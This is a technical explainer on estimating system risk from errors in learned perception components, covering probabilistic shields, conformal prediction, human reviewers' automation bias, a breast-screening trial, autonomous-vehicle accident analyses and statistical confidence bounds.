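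To build the shield, Scarbro and Mangal first bound the network's errors. For each true state, they count how often the network gives each reading and calculate a range that probably contains the true rate. These ranges replace the zeros in the taxiway model. For example, the network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, and the same method gives that error a probability between zero and about 0.18%, with 95% confidence.

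While the system runs, the shield keeps track of how likely each state is, given all the readings and actions so far. Because the error rates are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too. In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example there are two states, and the probability of the first is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in the first state and 20% to 40% of the time in the second. The updated probability of the first state is lowest when every range takes its least favourable value:

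(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

With the most favourable values it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state, the shield permits it only when the lower figure reaches a threshold the developer has chosen. The shield would permit the action at a threshold of 0.5 and block it at 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and permit the action at either threshold.

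Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields by simulating 200 runs of each. A run counted as failed if the system reached an unsafe state, and as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table gives results for each shield at the threshold where it had the fewest failures, using 20-step runs for TaxiNet and 25-step runs for a robot that avoids obstacles on a grid.

| What the shield uses | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
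|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | about 1–2% | about 98–99% |
| All readings, single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| All readings, ranges (sampled) | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| All readings, ranges (full calculation) | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The shield that used only the latest reading avoided failures mainly by stopping the system from doing anything. The full calculation with ranges was safer than the one with single error rates, but on the grid it got stuck much more often. For every 100 runs, it prevented 10 failures but caused 28 more stuck runs, so it is worthwhile only if a stuck run does less than about 36% of the harm of a failure. In a third test, balancing a pole on a cart, all the shields that could run did about equally well because the readings almost identified the state. The full calculation was too slow for that problem and for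 a fourth, larger one.

The shield also has a weak mathematical guarantee. With a threshold of 95%, each step has at least a 95% chance of being safe, so the chance that 20 steps are all safe is at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the TaxiNet simulations at that threshold, 66% of runs avoided failure.

### When the controller changes what the component sees

Another kind of shield uses conformal prediction. The network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single reading, and the developer uses test data to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee assumes that the test images and the images encountered in operation are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they are random draws from the same population.

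A controller can break that assumption by taking the system to different places. Suppose the sets contain the true state in 99% of images taken near the centre line and 59% of those taken far from it. If 90% of the test images were taken near the line, the overall figure is 95%. If a new controller, or the shield itself, makes the aircraft spend half its time far from the line, the figure falls to 79% with the same network.

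The shield by Scarbro and Mangal avoids this problem because it has separate error rates for each state, which don't depend on how often the aircraft visits that state. But it assumes that the true rates in use lie within the calculated ranges. On a dark taxiway they probably would not, because TaxiNet's accuracy differs so much between bright and dark images, and pooling thousands of images makes the ranges narrow. Errors that persist from one image to the next can also break the guarantee, because after one misreading the chance of another may be far above the range.

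Scarbro and Mangal also tested a conformal shield on a simulated version of TaxiNet. At its safest setting, it failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, compared with 32% and 46% for their own full calculation. The test assumed no shift in the images, so it doesn't show how either shield performs when its assumption doesn't hold.

### A reviewer who has seen the answer

Many systems use a person as the monitor. It is tempting to give that person a fixed error rate and multiply it by the component's, but people who see a computer's answer tend to be influenced by it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the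 system raised no alarm. The reviewer therefore needs two accuracy figures:

P(correct) = P(AI right) × P(person right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person right | AI wrong).

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* measured how often clinicians diagnosed children correctly with the help of a decision-support system. They were right in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. At these rates, clinicians using a system that is right 80% of the time would be right 58% of the time. If the system's accuracy fell to 60%, theirs would fall to 53.5%, so nearly a quarter of the system's decline would still reach patients.

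The cases that the system got wrong may also have been harder for people, which would explain part of the gap. The clinicians also reported more confidence when the system was on, whether or not it was right. The study calls that difference significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A person and an AI together can do worse than one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, it covers 370 results from 106 experiments, and the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did best on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content.

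The repair formula for chains suggests why. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer spoils a share *h* of its right answers and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones, the review helps only if

(1 − *p*) × *r* > *p* × *h*.

When the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if *r*, the share of wrong answers they repair, is more than nine times *h*, the share of right answers they overturn. A reviewer who repairs 30% of the wrong answers but overturns 10% of the right ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%. When the AI is right 99% of the time, *r* has to be more than 99 times *h*, so a reviewer who repairs half the errors still lowers accuracy if they overturn 1% of the correct answers. A more accurate AI therefore needs a more careful reviewer, but long runs of correct answers give people less reason to stay alert. The safety driver in the test car that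 killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a similar job, which was to watch the automated driving system and take over when it failed.

Human review can still be worthwhile despite the average result. A reviewer who catches a few deadly mistakes but adds a larger number of harmless ones lowers both accuracy and risk. To find out whether review reduces risk overall, someone has to measure harm in the combined system.

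### A trial of the whole system

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, came close to such a measurement. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists still read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

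The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next scheduled examination. The table combines the paper's rates with counts from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

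| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI screening as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI screening met that standard. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, despite what the newspaper's headline might suggest. The stronger result is that AI screening was no worse by the researchers' standard even though radiologists had much less to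 read. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the reduction in their workload at 44%.

The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even a 35% reduction would have meant only about 33 fewer. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have found, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel takes the more favourable view, because most of the extra cancers in an earlier analysis were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are themselves a stand-in for deaths, which take much longer to count.

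The trial is useful to an engineer because its result reflects the combined effect of all the inputs to this section's formulas, such as how often radiologists followed wrong scores and which cancers both they and the software missed. But the trial can't separate these effects, so its result may not carry over to another system. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, mostly with experienced radiologists.

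A new software version is also a new component. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on past Norwegian examinations. The later version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers, which screening had missed (about 45% with both versions). Some interval cancers leave no visible sign at screening, so no reader could have caught them. But under MASAI's rule, more than half of the examinations of women with interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two.

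*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement prevents the software from biasing the first two readings, but it still needs two human readers for every mammogram, so it doesn't achieve MASAI's saving in work.

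## Accidents traced back to component errors

Unlike the MASAI researchers, accident investigators can often trace harm to individual errors and responses, timed to a tenth of a second. However, they learn little about how often such sequences of events occur. The table lists four cases.

| Case | Component error | System's response | Missing or failed safeguard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Changing labels for a pedestrian and wrong predictions of her path | No emergency braking | Volvo's emergency braking was off, and the operator was looking down | One death |
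| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | Frontal collision classified as a side impact | The car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Nobody had to check before the car moved again | Serious injury |
| Waymo robotaxis, 2025 | False indication that the car was blocking a bus or other priority vehicle | Cars drove past stopped school buses | No rule put staying still first | 12 citations, no collisions |
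| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | Satellite receiver reported estimated positions as if they were measured | The autopilot steered off course | Officers did not compare a second receiver | Grounding, no injuries |

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents without assigning blame.

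| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
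| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the crash, so a test that only counted detections would have scored this as a success. The errors were in how the system classified her and predicted her path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a marked crossing only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

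Errors in the earlier invented examples were most dangerous when they persisted, but in Tempe much of the harm came from the software switching between labels. One steady wrong label would at least have preserved the record of the woman's movement across the road, although the software might still have expected a "bicycle" to follow its lane.

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when this second began. When it ended, the system was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow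 the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber also limited the braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. If the full 7 m/s² had been available immediately, the car would have hit at about 18 mph. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly.

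The single change with the strongest evidence behind it is leaving Volvo's own emergency braking on. Uber had disabled it because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17, mostly by giving her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British centre, also staged the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. The standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

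An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimates that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is related to automation bias and occurs when people stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed video of the remaining one.

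### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane beside a Cruise robotaxi. A Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 6 metres.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. The software lost track of the woman two seconds before impact and recognised her only intermittently afterwards. The car's own body blocked much of the laser sensors' view of the area close to it. The collision detector then classified the frontal impact as a side impact.

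That label determined what the car did next. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the car either pulled over or stayed where it was, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who was involved. Cruise said the side-impact label led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The manoeuvre ended when the software reacted to a wheel slipping against the woman's body. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

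Pulling over is a fallback, and its danger depends on whether someone is under the car, which the system had not determined. Suppose that moving with someone underneath causes 1,000 units of harm and blocking the lane causes 1. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. The system had just hit something and had lost track of a pedestrian two seconds earlier, so there was no basis for an estimate that low.

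Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without at least an override from remote assistance staff. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. Waiting for them would probably have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact.

Cruise describes that first impact as unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's own finding that the car could have avoided the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The figures support that finding. She was 6.6 metres away, and a car braking at 9 m/s² from 18.4 mph needs 3.8 metres to stop, which leaves about a third of a second to react. Few human drivers could react that fast, but a computer might. The software sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact.

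Both accounts depend on the same evidence. Smith (2024), commenting on the Quinn Emanuel report, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Cruise released the technical report with redactions, so an omission in it could mislead Cruise's critics as well as its defenders.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the flashing ends. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the defect, traces this to a software release of 20 August.

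The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way, and the feature moved it on. Neither part had caused this behaviour before the release. The filing does not specify whether the new prediction method was a learned component, or whether it was more accurate overall. If it was more accurate, this case closely resembles Wu and colleagues' self-defeating improvements.

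Waymo's repair reordered priorities so that staying still for a school bus came before getting out of another vehicle's way. It did not depend on perfect predictions. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

The new priorities did not end the school-bus violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This time the software was right to request a human check, but the check failed. Requiring the car to wait until the stop arm folds away, whatever the assistant answers, would probably have prevented the violation,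 but could leave the car stranded if it mistook something else for a stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Waymo's explanation may have been right for the autumn incidents but covered only one of several ways a vehicle can end up passing a school bus illegally.

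### A ship off course

The NTSB's Tempe report cites the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* as another case of automation complacency. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 when the antenna cable of its satellite receiver came loose. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

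The failure resembles that of the car that keeps a constant distance error, although no learned component was involved. The autopilot kept the reported position on the planned route, so the display looked right while the true position drifted by about half a mile an hour. The ship had a second, independent radio navigation receiver. An alarm for disagreement between that receiver's position and the reported one would probably have revealed the error many hours before the grounding.

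### Crash rates for whole fleets

Companies usually respond to such cases by citing crash rates. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, for all road users, the company claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones.

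These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on a human benchmark for the same kinds of roads. But they measure system risk more directly than any test of a detector, because the count includes every error that other parts of the system failed to correct. They also rest on a lot of driving; Government Technology quotes a statement that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025.

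A crash rate does not measure how often components fail, however. Suppose one fleet makes ten perception errors per 1,000 miles, and one error in a million causes a crash. Another makes one error per 1,000 miles, but one in 100,000 causes a crash. Both fleets crash once per 100 million miles, but the first needs better perception and the second needs better recovery. A new fault can also leave the crash rate unchanged. The August release introduced a fault that made Waymo's cars pass school buses, but it caused no collisions.

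Even a collision can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before impact, while the company's model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. But the comparison assumes that the human would also have started at 17 mph, and a careful person might have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave in those conditions.

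### Errors that did no harm

To estimate risk from an accident, an engineer needs to know how often the same error occurred without one. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from marked crossings, so the software had probably mislabelled some of them. The NTSB report gives no count of those cases, so nobody can tell whether changing labels led to a death once in ten such encounters or once in ten thousand.

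Using the distance driven on this route instead would overstate the death rate for Uber's testing as a whole, because the route is singled out for the death that happened there. The route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips make 560,000 miles, with one death. Uber also tested on four other routes around Tempe and in four other places, and including them would lower the rate.

The school-bus case comes closer to having a usable total number of encounters, because Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in the seven weeks from late September come to about one in 1,200 encounters. Both counts are doubtful, because some of the encounters may have involved buses that were not loading, and a citation requires a camera or police officer to record the violation. Austin's schools alone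 had documented 19 violations when Waymo announced the recall, although some may have had other causes.

A further complication is that five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include the rate.

### Hindsight

Warning signs are easier to see once we know how an accident ended. Koopman lists several the Cruise car could have used, such as the pedestrian standing still in the next lane and the Nissan heading for her. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision.

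How useful a warning sign is depends on how often it appears without an accident following. Suppose that of every 100,000 pedestrians who pause in the lane next to a robotaxi, one is thrown into its path by another car. Braking hard each time would cause 99,999 needless stops, some of them dangerous. Slowing slightly each time might still be worthwhile. Searching recordings of ordinary drives could show how often pedestrians pause there safely, which investigating a single crash can't.

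Some criticisms rest on standards that existed before the accident, so they do not depend on hindsight. California already required drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Uber's operator training covered people crossing outside marked crossings, so the company had foreseen the hazard that its software could not handle.

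Uber's decision to delay emergency braking is harder to judge, because false alarms may have been a real problem in 2018. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, which suggests the original worry was exaggerated, but the company had also changed much of the software by then.

Testing a repair on the original accident has a similar weakness. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's engineers knew which case the software had to handle, so the result is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a different pedestrian, who may walk differently or carry something else.

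Anyone who asks which single change would have prevented an accident also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. This is doubtful if accidents arise from interactions between parts and people, as some theories hold. For example, an operator who knows that Volvo's emergency braking is on may watch the road even less.

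## How sure the risk figures are

A sensor that misses 1 of 1,000 pedestrians has the same estimated miss rate, 0.1%, as one that misses 1,000 of a million. But with only 1,000 tests the true rate could easily be 0.3%, while with a million it is almost certainly between 0.09% and 0.11%. A risk figure therefore needs a second figure that shows how far the true value might be from the estimate.

### What a clean record proves

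Suppose a component fails with an unknown probability *p* on each trial, and *n* independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. Werling and colleagues' sensor missed none of 1,000 pedestrians. Its estimated miss rate was about 0.1%, and the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3%. The 95% means that if many teams calculated bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

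Aviation engineers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342 years for 1,000 units running day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same argument about cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles,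 or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Fleets have grown since then, but Waymo's first 100 million miles could at best have shown a death rate below 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so companies can draw conclusions about them far sooner. The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. A software release like Waymo's in August 2025 can introduce a new fault, and the miles driven before the release provide no evidence about that fault.

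Redundancy gets around the limit only if the channels fail independently. If two independent channels each fail no more than once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour no more than once in a billion hours. Each channel then needs only about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the joint rate is over 300 times the target. To rule out such a cause by testing, engineers would need to run the two channels together for three billion hours.

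### When not knowing the rate matters

Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities, that a component fails on 0.1% of uses or on 1.9%. The risk of a single use is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.019 = 0.01,

the same as for a component known to fail on 1% of uses. For a decision about one use, such as whether to brake now, only this average matters.

Over 100 uses, the expected number of failures is one whether or not the failure rate is known. But the chance of no failures is 0.53 when the rate is unknown, as with the 100-step chain whose tasks were either easy or hard, compared with 0.37 when it is known. Not knowing the rate also raises the chance of four or more failures from about 2% to 6%.

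Over 10,000 uses, a component with a known failure rate of 1% will fail about 100 times, give or take 20. The component with the unknown rate will fail either about 10 times or about 190. Chance variation averages out across a large fleet, but uncertainty about the failure rate does not, because every car runs the same software. A company that could pay for 120 accidents but not for 190 therefore needs to know more than the average failure rate.

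Uncertainty about the rate also makes a trial worthwhile. After 100 clean uses, the probability that the component has the lower rate rises from 50% to 86%, and the risk of the next use falls from 1% to about 0.35%. If the rate were already known to be 1%, a clean run would not change the estimated risk.

### From component rates to system risk

In an invented example, a car fails to brake if its camera and its radar both miss a pedestrian. In separate tests on 1,000 pedestrians each, the camera missed 10 and the radar missed 20. The table shows four ways to calculate the chance that both miss.

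| Method | Assumes | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the test results | Exact rates, independent misses | 0.02% |
| Sample from distributions | A prior for each rate, independent misses | 0.010% to 0.043% |
| Multiply the ends of 95% intervals | Independent misses | 0.006% to 0.056% |
| Use the intervals with any dependence | Nothing about how misses coincide | 0 to 1.8% |

Sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, starts with a probability distribution for each component's rate. The computer draws one rate for the camera and one for the radar, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The table's range covers the middle 95% of the results, assuming every rate was equally plausible before the tests. It describes what the analyst should believe under that assumption, and a different assumption would change the range. The draws must also reflect what the components share.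 If both sensors used the same software with the same unknown rate, the computer would have to draw one rate and use it for both.

Interval methods don't use the distributions. The 95% interval is 0.48% to 1.83% for the camera and 1.23% to 3.07% for the radar. Multiplying the two lower ends gives the lower end of the system's range, and multiplying the two upper ends gives the upper end. The range doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the guaranteed confidence that both are right is only 90%.

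Engineers can carry such intervals through a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. The two sensors form an AND gate, because both have to fail. If the car also fails when its brakes do, an OR gate combines the two causes:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(both miss)) × (1 − P(brakes fail)).

With a brake failure rate between 0.001% and 0.002%, the range for the whole car is 0.007% to 0.058%.

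A Bayesian network can include the reasons why failures coincide. It gives each event a probability for every combination of that event's causes. Suppose the camera misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 8% in fog, while the radar misses 1.5% in clear weather and 10% in fog. If fog accounts for between 5% and 10% of encounters, the chance that both miss is between 0.047% and 0.087%, at least twice the product of their overall miss rates. The network assumes that the sensors miss independently once the weather is fixed, so omitting another shared cause, such as mud, would still make the result too low.

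Imprecise probability works with a set of distributions when the evidence can't justify choosing one. The table's last row allows any amount of overlap between the two sensors' misses. If the misses never coincide, the joint rate is zero, and if every camera miss is also a radar miss, it equals the camera's rate. Most of the doubt about this car is therefore about how often the misses coincide, and more separate tests of each sensor would not resolve it. Testing both sensors on the same 1,000 pedestrians would help much more. If they never missed the same person, the upper bound would fall from 1.8% to 0.3%.

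The set can also represent disagreement about a prior, as in the voting study. Suppose experts put the probability that the earlier component has its lower failure rate anywhere between 20% and 80%. Before any trial, the risk of one use is between 0.46% and 1.54%. After 100 clean uses, it is between 0.17% and 0.81%. The experts would then all agree that the risk is acceptable if the limit is 1%, but they would need more evidence to agree if the limit is 0.5%.

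### Intervals in a closed loop

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their taxiing aircraft's failure probability with a program called FACT. It treats each probability in the Markov chain as an unknown, writes the failure probability as a formula in those unknowns, and uses the image counts to find the lowest and highest values the formula can plausibly take. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but only for runs of four steps, because longer runs exceeded a two-hour limit. With a single estimate for each probability in the chain, a 30-step calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

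To extend the analysis to four steps, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out errors that never occurred in the test images. Leaving them out made very little difference over three steps, where they could compare the two versions. Another problem was that the intervals for the very small probability that the guard stops the aircraft did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. They suspect that the optimiser can't handle such small numbers, which would be a problem in this field because target probabilities are often even smaller.

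The image counts also give a rough 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.1% for the earlier two-step example, in which the aircraft exceeds its heading limit with probability 0.98%. The interval is narrow because the test set is large, but it accounts only for chance in which images were included. If one misreading in ten persisted into the next image, the risk would be 3.5%, far outside the interval. More images of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not move it towards 3.5%.

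In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) added a check on whether such a model still fits when the surroundings change. They divide the possible states into tiles and count how often the perception system gives each reading in each tile. From these counts they calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals, which contain every rate reasonably consistent with the observed count. They use the intervals to build an interval Markov model, which has a range for each error probability. A model checker then searches the ranges for the values that make failure most likely.

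In the paper's main simulation, an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.58, while the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each test in the original surroundings. A low guarantee like this doesn't mean the system is dangerous. Much of the gap comes from the tiles, because the checker may assume the worst position within each one. In a small comparison, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the guarantee from 0.036 to 0.9998. The main results also used half-unit tiles, but the guarantee from the usual starting point was only 0.69. The paper does not explain this difference.

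Peper and colleagues check the model's fit in a new environment by collecting new readings and calculating, for each tile, the probability that the true error rates lie within the model's intervals. Suppose the model allows an error rate of up to 5% in a tile, and 50 new images contain no errors. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the new rate is within the interval is 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or 93%. With ten error-free images, it is only 43%. A low probability can therefore result from too little data rather than a bad fit.

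The check combines the tiles by taking the median. In four tests in the original surroundings, the median was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a large constant offset in the readings, it was always zero, and the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The check separated these cases perfectly, but the comparison left out smaller offsets, where it was unclear whether the model still applied. The median can also hide a poor fit in the tiles that matter most. Only 6% of TaxiNet's test images show an aircraft at the far right, where a wrong turn takes it off the taxiway, and the fit there could be very poor without changing the median.

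Another problem with the stated confidence is that the published procedure adjusts for the number of possible readings in a tile but not for the number of tiles. Each of the 576 tiles has up to a 5% chance of a wrong interval, so the chance that all the intervals are right could be far below 95%.

An engineer also has to choose how wide to make the intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they also include worse cases, so the checker can guarantee only a lower probability of success. The result has two parts, such as "95% confidence that the model fits, and at least a 99% chance of success if it does". If the confidence is treated as a probability, the overall chance of success is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%.

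### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which one of the shields used to choose sets of possible states, can also limit the size of the next error without assuming any particular distribution of errors. An engineer measures *N* errors on calibration data, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

(*N* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

If the next error comes from the same source as the calibration errors, it will be no larger than the limit with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration errors and α at 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest of them, because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order and is within the limit in 95 of them.

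That argument requires exchangeable data, as the shield's guarantee did. If the calibration images show daytime roads and the car now drives at night, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the guarantee fails. The method is also limited by the amount of test data. A guarantee at the level of one in a billion would need at least 999,999,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

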